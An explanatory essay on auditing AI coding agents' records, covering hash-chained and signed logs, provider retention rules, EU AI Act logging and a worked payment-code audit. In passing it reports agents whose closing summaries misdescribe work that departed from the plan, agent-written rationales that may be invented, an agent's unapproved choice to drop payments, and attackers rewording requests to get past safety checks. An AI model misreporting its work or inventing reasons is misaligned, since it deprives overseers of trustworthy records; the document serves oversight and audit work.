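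A log is poor evidence of what the developer wanted. A line such as "The user won't mind losing a few payments" is the model's guess unless the developer wrote something to that effect, so the auditor has to check the instructions. If the model logged the provider's limit as the reason for three attempts, the auditor can report this and check that the limit existed in January, but should leave open whether the limit was why the model wrote the code that way.

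The least defensible use of a reasoning log is to approve an output because the log shows no apparent problems. An auditor who suspects that the agent fitted the payment code to its tests needs to run the code on failed payments that the tests did not include.

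## Showing that a record has not been altered

Suppose the log for the payment code contains a warning from the agent, "This will lose some customers' payments", followed two minutes later by the developer's approval. When customers complain, the warning becomes evidence against the company, which also keeps the log. Anyone there who can edit the file could remove the warning, and an auditor who saw only the edited file couldn't tell. Even if nobody has changed the file, the company can't prove that.

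In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that nobody can trust the party that writes and keeps the log. They consider it impractical to stop that party from altering or destroying its own records, so they try to make any alteration detectable. Developers of logs for AI agents have adopted the same aim and much of the same mathematics.

### A hash chain with three entries

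Most of these systems calculate their hashes with SHA-256, a function that makes it practically impossible to find a second text with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

h₁ = H(0, e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃).

H is the hash function, e₁ to e₃ are the contents of the entries, and a row of zeros serves as the previous hash for the first entry. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to four characters.

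| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer: "Stop failed payments from piling up" | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent: "This will lose some customers' payments" | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Developer approves version 4f1 | b94a | 20d7 |

To check the log, an auditor recalculates every hash and confirms that each entry contains the correct hash of the one before.

If someone changes entry 2 to "All tests pass", the new text gives the hash e35f, but the file still has b94a, so the check fails at entry 2. If they then replace b94a with e35f in entry 2, the check fails at entry 3, which still has b94a as its previous hash. Correcting that changes entry 3's own hash from 20d7 to 61c8. Once they store 61c8 as well, the check passes for all three entries.

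Someone who controls the whole log can therefore rewrite it quickly. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) reports that his program recalculated the hashes of 100,000 entries in 1.21 seconds. Only someone who had kept a copy of 20d7 from before the edit would notice the change.

Git's commit history is also a hash chain, but the student team in Brazil still replaced its history with a backdated one. The evidence against the team came from GitHub's separate activity log.

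Even people who build these tools can overstate what a chain does. The PyPI page for *halo-record*, an open-source recorder for AI agents, says that a chain held by the operator alone proves that nobody edited or reordered the entries. Readers of brian_kuan's *Show HN* announcement of the tool asked why the holder could not edit the entries and then recalculate the chain. The holder could do so, and brian_kuan agreed in his reply that the protection comes from publishing checkpoints as the log grows.

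### Signatures and outside copies

A digital signature makes the rewriting harder. The signer uses a private key to produce a code for the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the code was made with that private key for that exact text. An intruder who edits entry 2 without the private key can recalculate the hashes but can't produce a valid signature. But if the company itself holds the key, it can sign "All tests pass" just as easily as it signed the warning.

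An outside copy of the last hash closes that gap. In halo-record, a party called a witness periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash, without seeing the contents of the entries. If a customer stored "3 entries, 20d7" in January, an auditor in November can recalculate the hashes for the first three entries and compare the result with 20d7, however long the log has become.

The outside copy also reveals missing entries at the end of the log. If the company deletes entry 3, the first two still form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, tested a check that caught changed entries and forged signatures. It missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should have been.

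The company has to lodge the hash before the dispute. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old record can't show that nobody changed it before the signature, and the same applies to an outside copy. If the company lodges its first hash in November, the auditor can't tell from it whether the file was changed between January and November. Entries written since the latest outside copy are also unprotected, so a company that lodges a hash every hour has up to an hour to rewrite them.

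### The four integrity levels

Nian and colleagues rate how well a log is protected on a scale from 0 to 3. The right-hand column applies their scale to the payment example and is not part of the scale itself.

| Level | Protection | How the company could still remove the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Anyone with access can change entries without detection | Edit the file |
| 1, append-only | The storage system prevents deletion and reordering, but no hashes bind the entries | Get around the storage system's controls |
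| 2, hash-chained | Changing one entry invalidates the links after it | Recalculate the chain |
| 3, signed | A third party can verify entries without relying on the original system | Recalculate the chain and sign it again, if it has the key |

The scale has no level for an outside copy of the hash. An unsigned chain whose hashes a customer receives every day would be at level 2, but it would protect that customer better than a level 3 log whose key was held by the same company that held the log. An auditor should therefore ask which level the log meets, who holds the key, and who else has a copy of the hash.

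Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed protected their records in a way that would expose tampering. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed standard, may do little to change this because it requires hash chaining but leaves signatures optional.

### What the protection costs

Nian and colleagues take their overhead figure from Aegis, a program that two of them helped build. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes how the program intercepts each tool call before the agent carries it out, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. The program signs a record of each decision and adds the record to a hash chain. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. By comparison, a call to a language model usually takes between one and 30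 seconds.

The 8.3 milliseconds include extracting the text of the call, sending it to the checking program and back, and testing it against the policies. Yuan and colleagues give no separate figure for hashing and signing, which probably account for little of the total. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), which tests another way of controlling agents, reports a median of 39 to 56 microseconds (millionths of a second) for adding an entry to a chain in memory. When the same group's commercial product wrote its entries to a database, the median was 6.34 milliseconds, though over only 20 writes. Storing an entry seems to take far longer than protecting it, so a team that already stores its logs has little reason to reject a hash chain as too slow.

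### Four systems and who holds the evidence

With AuditWeave, the organisation that runs the AI keeps a single file of chained entries. The file can cover a model's output and the data processing behind it, and a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to its sources.

The design in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also leaves the file with the organisation. It allows for signatures and for copies of the hash kept outside the organisation, but the prototype has neither.

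With halo-record, the vendor of the agent keeps the log and the customer can check it. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, notes that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the customer. The developer hopes to fund the project by running a witness service, but one reader of his announcement pointed out that no well-known organisation offers one yet.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lets the operator keep the log but regularly puts hashes of it on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls.

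| System | Evidence held outside the operator | Median or best time per entry | Detection of alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | None | 22.4 µs, against 0.24 µs without the chain | 2,000 of 2,000 |
| Ojewale and colleagues | None in the prototype | No figure | No test |
| halo-record | A count and a hash, if there is a witness | No figure | No test |
| Agent Flight Recorder | One 32-byte hash per batch of entries | 47.6 µs, against 20.3 µs for a plain log | All, at ten positions for each of four attacks |

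The two sets of timings come from different machines and different kinds of entry, so they don't show which program is faster.

Nakrani tested four alterations 500 times each: changing a field, swapping two entries, deleting an entry and inserting a forged one. The program detected every alteration. He rightly presents this as confirmation that the program works as designed, since a chain must expose these changes if the attacker doesn't recalculate it. His check as described doesn't test the log against an expected length, so it would miss the deletion of the final entry, and the random deletions probably never removed that entry. He acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recalculate everything, and leaves outside copies to future work.

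Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately tested changes to the end of a log of 10,000 invented events. The chain alone did not detect edits or deletions of the final entry, because each entry stored only the hash of the one before it, so no entry stored the hash of the last.

One logging program groups its entries into batches of 100. It builds a Merkle tree from each batch by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until a single hash, called the root, remains. It then hashes each root together with the previous batch's root, so that a missing batch can be detected. A tree also reduces the data needed to check one entry. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that an event was present, whereas a plain hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

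The blockchain made a difference in only one of the four attacks, in which an operator keeps two versions of a log, one with the warning and one without, and shows each to a different party. Both versions are valid chains, so checking either one alone cannot reveal the deception. Bindschaedler and colleagues detected it in all ten trials by comparing the second version with the hashes already on the blockchain. They estimate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

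Most teams would not need a blockchain. The researchers themselves say that storage nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be simpler when both sides have agreed on one. A blockchain is useful when two organisations have a dispute but never chose a neutral party.

### How much intent the protected entries contain

The Agent Flight Recorder has a field called "intent", but it contains only the tool the model proposed to use and the inputs to that tool. For the payment code, this would be the command to write the file, without the purpose of the code or the reason for writing it. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately exclude the chain of thought because its form varies between models, it may contain private or proprietary material, and a provider's contract may forbid storing it.

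halo-record stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the raw arguments. AuditWeave can store the hash of a source document, such as a spec, without copying the document. An auditor could use that hash to confirm which version of the payment spec the agent received, provided that someone had kept the spec itself. Keeping only hashes in the chain also makes it possible to delete personal data later without breaking the links, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) does in its system for authorising agents' actions.

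Ojewale and colleagues come closest to recording what people wanted. When someone approves a dataset or a deployment, their program prompts for the person responsible, the rationale, the scope and any conditions, and adds the answers to the chain. Their entries cover a model's training, evaluation and release, but not an agent's individual edits. A team could collect the same information whenever a developer approves an agent's code.

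### False, missing and invented entries

None of these methods ensures that an entry is true. Nakrani assumes that the program records events accurately. If the agent writes "user approved" when nobody did, the chain preserves the false statement just as it would a true one. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that nobody can trust the entries a machine writes after an attacker has taken it over.

Entries can also be missing from the start. Aegis doesn't record calls that an agent makes outside the software it monitors, and the Agent Flight Recorder can't show an action that never reached it. Special hardware could certify that the operator was running an unmodified recorder, which would make the recorder harder to bypass, but Bindschaedler and colleagues have not built this and do not expect it to guarantee a complete record.

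A recorded reason may be invented too, like the agent's claim that the team had considered setting failed payments aside for staff. If the agent wrote that in January, an intact chain with an outside copy of its hash would show that the sentence existed then and that nobody had changed it since. It could not show that the team considered the option or that the stated reason determined the code. Ojewale and colleagues make the general point that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes.

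The date is still useful. If a customer received the hash in January, the auditor can tell that the company did not make up the reason after the complaints arrived in March.

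## How long records are kept

A hash that a customer received in January can prove in November that nobody has changed the payment log, but only if someone still has the log. By default, many of these records last about a month. A Claude Code session from 14 January would disappear from the developer's machine in mid-February, before customers complained in March. The project's history might still link the disputed lines to that session, but the session record would be gone.

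### The customer's copy and the provider's copy

A session usually leaves two copies of the conversation. The agent program writes one on the developer's machine, and the provider receives the other because its servers run the model. Each copy has its own deletion schedule, so a team that keeps one longer does not change when the other is deleted.

By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts from the developer's machine after 30 days. According to Anthropic, the customer can set any period of one day or more. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the deletion a "nasty default behavior" and published a setting that extends the period to 99,999 days. In recent versions, the 30-day limit normally doesn't apply to sessions started or last continued in Anthropic's desktop app. Two developers on the same team could therefore do similar work in January, and by March only the one who used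 the desktop app would still have the transcript.

The local file is worth keeping for an audit because, besides the conversation, it can hold the standing instructions and tool definitions that Claude Code sent to the model. But it is not encrypted, and if the agent reads a file of passwords, the passwords end up in the transcript. One of Anthropic's suggestions for reducing this risk is to delete transcripts sooner, but auditors need them kept longer.

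In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises to delete within 30 days its copy of what business customers send and receive through its programming interface (API). Anthropic's *Data usage* gives the same standard period for Claude Code under commercial terms. OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days. It may also store a reply so that the customer's program can continue the conversation later.

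| Record | Who holds it | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code transcript from the terminal | Customer | 30 days |
| Claude Code transcript from the desktop app | Customer | No age limit |
| Prompts and replies sent through Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs | OpenAI | Up to 30 days |
| Replies stored by OpenAI's Responses interface | OpenAI | At least 30 days |
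| OpenAI's compliance logs for business and university workspaces | OpenAI, with downloads for the customer | 30 days |

"Up to 30 days" is the maximum time a provider will normally keep the data, but an auditor needs to know the minimum. OpenAI describes its abuse-monitoring logs as a means of enforcing its policies, not as an archive for customers. A team that wants to read the payment session in March therefore has to save its own copy.

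Both providers make exceptions. If Anthropic's automatic checks flag a conversation as a violation of its usage policy, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the scores from those checks for up to seven. It keeps user feedback and the associated data for five years. Individuals on consumer plans who let Anthropic train models on their conversations also agree to have them kept for five years. These exceptions are not a dependable way to preserve an ordinary coding session at work.

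### Six years for some Claude Enterprise customers

Companies on the Claude Enterprise plan can have records kept much longer. If a company turns on Anthropic's Compliance API, an interface through which reviewers retrieve employees' conversations, Anthropic stores transcripts of the Claude Code sessions that run on employees' machines. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* gives the default period as six years. A company can choose a different period, but the maximum is 30 days if it has set up its account for US health data.

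These transcripts contain the user's prompts, the model's replies, and the text of tool calls and their results. They also include project instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, because the agent sends them as part of the conversation. They never include the model's reasoning, the system prompt, or the tool definitions. Tool inputs and results are each cut off at 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer requests more, up to about one megabyte. A placeholder replaces every image. If the developer had explained the payment problem by pasting in a screenshot of the overloaded queue, the auditor would learn only that there had been an image.

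Anthropic does not capture Claude Code sessions that use an API key, run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms, or run on Anthropic's own cloud machines. It also has no transcripts of local sessions from before a customer turned on the interface. In its training material for customers, Anthropic warns that nobody can fill such gaps later and recommends turning on recording before employees get access.

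Anthropic also deletes a transcript piece by piece, because the retention period applies separately to each call to the model. If a session runs for several weeks, the beginning expires first, which is bad for an audit of intent because the opening message often contains the purpose. In the payment session, "Stop failed payments from piling up" would be deleted before the routine messages about formatting and tests. Lengthening the period later does not restore expired records.

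OpenAI's compliance logs cover workspaces on the ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI advises customers who need the logs for longer than 30 days to set up a system that downloads them continuously. This is more work for the customer than a six-year default, but it gives them a copy that later changes to OpenAI's policies can't affect.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider processes the prompt and returns the reply without storing either. Customers have to apply for it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that Anthropic enables ZDR separately for each organisation, so a company's new subsidiary account doesn't inherit it. OpenAI also requires approval, and once a customer has ZDR, OpenAI ignores any request from the customer's software to store a reply.

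Despite its name, zero data retention (ZDR) allows some data to be kept. Anthropic may still keep a flagged session for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images that its checks identify as possible child sexual abuse material. ZDR also doesn't cover features that need storage to work. For example, Anthropic's batch service, which processes large numbers of requests in the background, keeps data for 29 days even if the customer has ZDR. Anthropic also notes that an employer's ZDR arrangement doesn't cover a developer who signs in with a personal account.

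ZDR removes the provider's copy, but Claude Code still writes a transcript on the developer's machine unless someone has turned that off. The Compliance API returns nothing for a ZDR session, so this local file may be the only record of what the developer asked for, and by default it lasts 30 days. Choosing ZDR to protect confidential work therefore makes it more important for an organisation to keep its own archive.

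### Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their conversations with these models for 30 days. Customers with zero data retention had to give it up, at least for part of their account, to use the models.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. A thief with stolen login details may spread an attack over several sessions and accounts, so software that checks each request and immediately discards it would miss the pattern. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes another case from Anthropic's help pages, in which an attacker rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets through. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*,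 Anthropic predicted that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule and that the company might lose business, but it still considered the rule essential.

On 19 August, OpenAI argued against mandatory storage in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), saying that it conflicts with many organisations' security duties and their promises to clients. OpenAI agreed that serious risks can emerge over several interactions, and added that an agent may drift away from its instructions during a long task. It previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which keeps the customer's content in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. Automatic checks look for patterns across the stored conversations and send OpenAI an alert that gives only the type of suspected activity. The customer can investigate the alert and decide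 whether to share the conversations.

Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement within weeks. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes this to pressure from business customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design much like OpenAI's, in which the customer can store the monitored data in its own cloud account and hold the keys. Software scans a rolling window of that data, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including banks and law firms, whose rules tightly restrict who may see certain documents.

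Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default minimum retention period for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2 from November. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for a limited time while they wait for the new system. OpenAI has moved slightly in the opposite direction. Its documentation now lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option, but OpenAI reserves the right to make specific models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers after written notice. Both companies now want a store of recent conversations that software can search, and they differ mostly over who holds it and what happens by default.

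*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written in August, objects that a promise that employees can't read the data is weaker than a promise that no person or software can read it. Software has to decrypt a conversation to scan it, wherever the conversation is stored. At that time, neither company had explained how its software would do this or published an independent audit of its design.

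An auditor of ordinary work gains little from either system. The companies designed them to find attackers in recent traffic, and the record of the payment session would still have been gone by March under a rolling 30-day window, as it was under the default settings. But a company that has to set up its own storage for safety monitoring has already solved some practical problems of keeping an archive, such as choosing who may read it.

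### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor how it operates after its release. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can set a different period in either case.

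Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that count as "high-risk", such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Writing ordinary business software is not on the list, so these articles would not normally require logging for the agent that wrote the payment code.

An amendment published in July also delayed the duties, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The start date for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For high-risk systems under the EU's existing product safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028.

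Even when the duties apply, the logs will not have to contain intent. The Act's most specific logging requirements are for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result, but they need not include the purpose of the search.

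For example, an employer that uses AI to rank job applicants could meet Article 12 with a log showing that the system ranked an applicant 41st at 10:04 and that a recruiter opened the list at 10:20. The applicant may want to know why the employer gave so much weight to uninterrupted employment, and whether anyone had considered people who took time off to care for a child. Keeping the log for six years instead of six months would not help, because nobody recorded that information.

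The Act comes closer to requiring a record of intent in its rules on technical documentation. The provider of a high-risk system must document the main design choices and the reasons for them, and must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. If a coding agent helped to build the ranking system, the provider would still have to explain the main design choices, including any that the agent made without asking. The requirement does not extend to each ranking, report or program that the system later produces.

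### How many questions a retention period covers

A team can estimate what a deletion schedule will cost it if it has some idea of when questions arise. The numbers here are invented. Let half of all audit questions about a piece of work arise within 180 days of the session that produced it, and let the chance of a first question be the same on every day until one comes. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution, and the share of questions that arise within *d* days is

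P(T ≤ d) = 1 − 2^(−d/180).

Keeping records for 30 days would cover 1 − 2^(−1/6), or about 11%, of the questions. The transcript would already be gone for the other 89%. Six months, the median, would cover about half. To cover 90%, the team would have to keep its records for 598 days, or about 20 months.

The result depends heavily on the median:

| Retention period | Median wait of 90 days | Median wait of 180 days | Median wait of 365 days |
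|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| 180 days | 75% | 50% | 29% |
| 1 year | 94% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 years | Over 99% | 94% | 75% |
| 6 years | Over 99% | Over 99% | 98% |

A 30-day retention period performs badly in every column. Extending retention from 30 to 180 days helps far more than extending it from two years to six, unless questions tend to arrive very late.

In practice, coverage would be lower, because someone has to find and copy the transcript before the deletion date. If records are kept for 30 days and the company takes 14 days to connect a complaint with a session, only questions raised in the first 16 days are in time. If the median time before a question is raised is 180 days, this reduces coverage from 11% to 6%.

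The assumption of a constant daily chance may also be wrong. Many faults appear as soon as people start using the code, which would favour short periods. A yearly audit would favour longer ones, because if every question about January's work comes the following January, records kept for 30 days or six months would be gone before any of them. The table also gives each question equal weight, although a lawsuit two years later may matter more than a dozen queries in the first week. A team with a list of past incidents could replace the invented median with the actual times between the work and the questions about it.

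### Privacy, confidentiality and lawsuits

Privacy law is one obstacle to keeping everything for six years, which would be the simplest response to these figures. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, connects this limit with OpenAI's 30-day period. An agent that investigates missing payments may read hundreds of customers' names and bank details, and all of them can end up in the transcript. The Compliance API returns such data unmasked.

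The GDPR does not set a fixed limit on how long records can be kept. A company could justify keeping an instruction for two years if it can show that disputes about its payment code commonly arise within that time. It would be much harder to justify keeping every customer record that the agent happened to read while carrying it out.

Confidentiality is a separate concern, because a document can be sensitive without containing personal data. Each additional copy is something an intruder can steal or a court can demand. Some organisations have turned down a better model to avoid creating another copy. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 under the June rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have stored the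 puzzles.

Lawsuits can override a deletion schedule. In the United States, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must preserve the relevant records, an obligation known as a litigation hold. Once customers threaten to sue over the missing payments, the company must stop its automatic deletions, including those that Claude Code runs on each developer's laptop. A hold that begins in March can't restore a January transcript that Claude Code deleted in February.

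A provider can face such an obligation too. In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. According to OpenAI, the newspaper's demand affected API customers unless they had ZDR. The 30-day limit was therefore not a guarantee for the customers who had relied on it. In August, it was still an open question whether a court could demand logs that a customer stores for a provider's safety checks.

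A company also has a self-serving reason to prefer short retention periods, since they delete evidence that could be used against it. A deletion schedule that it adopted years earlier for privacy reasons will remove the agent's damaging warning about lost payments as effectively as editing the file would, and this is legal as long as nobody expects a lawsuit. An auditor who finds no transcript should therefore ask when the company set its retention period and whether it made any exceptions.

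The developer's instructions, the approvals and the stated reasons in a transcript take up little space and usually contain few customer details. Most of the bulk and personal data comes from the files and query results that the agent read. A team could keep the instructions and approvals for years and delete the tool results after a few months. It would lose some evidence of what the model had seen, such as the test output that led to a repair. That loss seems acceptable for most code, but not for work where the data itself is likely to be disputed. The team should copy the instructions word for word, since a summary may leave out a limit that matters later.

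### What people can recover without logs

If every copy of the transcript is gone, the auditor still has the code, its version history and whatever the developer remembers. Nian and colleagues examine whether the text itself can reveal more, using a method called implicit execution tracing, which hides a signature in the words each agent writes.

A language model chooses each token according to the probabilities of the candidates. The method shifts those probabilities slightly, using a secret key that belongs to one agent. Readers don't notice the shift, but over a long enough passage the chosen tokens fit that agent's key better than any other. An auditor who has the keys slides a window along the finished text, scores each stretch against every key, and looks for the points where the best match changes, which are probably where one agent's contribution ended and another's began.

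Nian and colleagues tested this on groups of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, around a central agent or in a tree. The method assigned 82–87% of the tokens to the right agent. The segments it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 81–84%, measured as the text both segments share divided by all the text either covers. For example, if an agent wrote lines 40 to 49 and the method attributed lines 41 to 50 to it, the segments would share nine of the eleven lines they cover, or 82%. The method also largely recovered the order in which one agent's text followed another's, with a similarity score of 0.91–0.95.

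The method did much worse in a harder test that removed every agent identifier. It attributed 21.5–24.5% of the work to the right agent, compared with 0–4.2% for the alternatives. Nian and colleagues call this result non-trivial, but an auditor could not base a finding about responsibility on attributions that are wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

The method also cannot help with work that already exists, because whoever runs the model has to add the hidden signal while the agents write and then keep the keys. A company that forgot to save its transcripts is unlikely to have arranged for such a signal. The method is more useful when work passes between several companies and gets separated from its logs, as when someone pastes an agent's report into an email.

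In the payment example, a successful recovery might show that one agent wrote the three attempts and a second agent added the step that drops the payment. The auditor would then know which component to investigate. Nian and colleagues say the method can't repair a record that someone has altered or check whether an action complied with a policy. It also can't show why the second agent added that step, or whether the developer had asked for it, because the signature identifies only the writer.

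## Judging an output from its record

Suppose the company kept everything, and in November an auditor opens the file on the payment code. It contains the developer's messages, a spec, a decision record, a reasoning log and an approval. Several of these explain the code, and the agent wrote some of the explanations. The auditor needs to check the code against the instructions before being persuaded by any of the explanations.

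### The audit in four steps

1. Fix the question, naming the version, the dates and the behaviour in dispute.
2. Restore the instructions and the spec as they stood when the agent did the work.
3. Compare the agent's actions and the code's behaviour with those documents.
4. Look for reasons and approvals.

For the payment code, the question could be whether the people responsible wanted version 4f1 to drop a payment after its third failure and, if not, what went wrong. Writing the question down first matters because people adjust their standards to what they find. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use a web-browsing agent. One participant asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had returned five of the six, and decided that five was probably good enough. Users can relax their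 own requirements, but an auditor can't do it for them.

In the second step, the auditor sets aside everything written after 14 January, including later versions of the spec and the project's instruction file.

The third step relies on the log of tool calls and on running the code, because the agent's closing message leaves out too much. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared closing messages with tool-call logs in 5,851 real coding sessions. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. Much of what they omitted is harmless, since nobody needs a list of every file the agent opened. But the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its closing message tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. The message is therefore least reliable for detecting departures from the plan.

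An auditor needs to search for approvals separately. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents and found that most of them clearly described the agents' tools and traces. The paper points out that a record of an agent calling a service doesn't show who authorised the call or whether anyone checked the result.

If the record can't settle one of these steps, the auditor reports that step as undecidable and continues with the others. Nobody has tested whether this order produces better verdicts. Explanations are left until last because of experiments on how people respond to them.

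### The payment case with four different records

With only the code, the auditor can run a payment that fails every time and confirm that it disappears after the third attempt. The version history dates this behaviour to 14 January. The auditor can conclude that version 4f1 loses payments, but not whether anyone intended it to. The company can therefore repair the code, but it doesn't have enough evidence to blame the developer or the agent.

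If the record also includes the prompt, the auditor can see that the developer wrote "Stop failed payments from piling up" and, earlier in the session, that staff must not have to clear failures by hand. Neither these messages nor that day's instruction file mentions losing a payment. If the transcript is complete, the auditor can conclude that the developer did not ask during the session for payments to be dropped, and that the agent did not disobey an explicit instruction given there. The request was vague enough to allow several solutions, and the agent chose one, though a spec might still have ruled it out.

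The November spec requires the program to email the customer after a third failure, but its history shows that a developer added this requirement in April, after the complaints. On 14 January, the spec required three attempts and did not cover what should happen next. The agent therefore met every written requirement at the time. The auditor can report that the people responsible left a gap and the agent filled it, but cannot report whether anyone accepted the result.

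The decision record gives workload as the reason for not setting failed payments aside for staff. But the agent wrote that sentence and didn't link it to any message from a person, so the auditor can't treat it as evidence of a human decision. The reasoning log contains the warning "This will lose some customers' payments", and the code-hosting server recorded the developer's approval two minutes later.

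The verdict then depends on what the developer saw. If the screen showed only the closing message, "Added a limit of three attempts; all tests pass," the developer approved the version without being told about the lost payments. Dropping them was then an unapproved choice by the agent, which the vague instruction and incomplete spec made possible. If the screen also showed the warning, the approval is strong evidence that the developer knowingly accepted the loss. In either case, the log doesn't prove why the agent chose to drop payments. To judge whether the developer should have read the code before approving it, the auditor would need the company's rules as they stood in January.

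Different records would put the fault elsewhere, even though the code is identical:

| What the dated record contains | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The developer wrote "drop the payment after the third failure" | The instruction, which the agent followed |
| The January spec required an alert to staff, and no later instruction changed this | The agent's departure from the spec |
| The January spec required an alert, but the developer later told the agent to remove it and nobody updated the spec | The outdated spec, if the later instruction was sound |
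| Nobody mentioned the third failure, and the developer never saw what the agent had chosen | The unapproved choice, and the gap that left room for it |

An audit can find more than one of these faults. In the third row, for example, the spec needs correcting, and the instruction to remove the alert may also have been a mistake.

### A complete record and a useful one

A system can fill in every field of a record without helping an auditor. *AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) describes a system built to make generated programs easier to inspect, which is a good test of the difference between a complete record and a useful one. Before writing any code, the system divides a task into parts and gives each one a permanent identifier, a goal and a contract specifying what the part receives and must return. Every piece of code belongs to exactly one part. The system files test results and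 repairs under the same identifier, so a reviewer can go from a line of code to the part of the plan it implements.

Huang and colleagues audited the records from 200 programming exercises. The record for each part of a program had four required fields: code, contract, provenance and checks. On average, 97.25% of a program's final records had something in all four. The researchers state that this figure doesn't measure whether the contents are correct.

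For the payment code, such a record might contain the contract "make at most three attempts, then remove the payment from the queue", along with the matching code and a passed check. Every field would be filled in, but the contract would be the model's own interpretation of the request. The auditor would learn which lines drop the payment, but not whether anyone wanted the payment dropped.

A second experiment tested whether the links were right. The researchers planted one fault in each of 100 working programs and let AuditCoder choose which parts to rewrite. It chose parts in 93 cases and declined in seven. People who inspected the choices found that 88 of the 93 included the faulty part. This is better evidence of usefulness than the completeness figure, because a record with every field filled in but wrong links would have failed the test.

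But the links did not lead to more repairs. AuditCoder fixed 85 of the 100 faults, while two systems without this kind of record fixed 86 and 87. Any advantage would therefore have to come from helping people, but Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the records made developers more accurate or saved them work. The exercises were also small Python programs, where finding the right part is easier than in a large project.

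### What reviewers report

Practitioners say that missing intent makes their work harder. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, used language models to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and built a causal theory from those claims by hand. In this theory, when intent is lost, reviewers work more slowly because they have to reconstruct the code's purpose, catch fewer errors because they have nothing to compare the code with, and lose motivation because nobody can tell them the reason for it.

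These mechanisms are plausible, but Agarwal, Miller and colleagues present them as proposals for others to test. Their sources are public opinions, some of which may come from vendors or language models.

The researchers also analysed public GitHub projects. The developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. An approval in the record may therefore come from the same person who gave the vague instruction, and that person is poorly placed to notice what it left out.

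*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about reviewing human and AI work. Of the 158 who described AI work as harder to approve, 47 mentioned unclear intent or reasons, or doubts about whether the submitter understood the change. One wrote, "With AI-generated code there's no author intent to appeal to".

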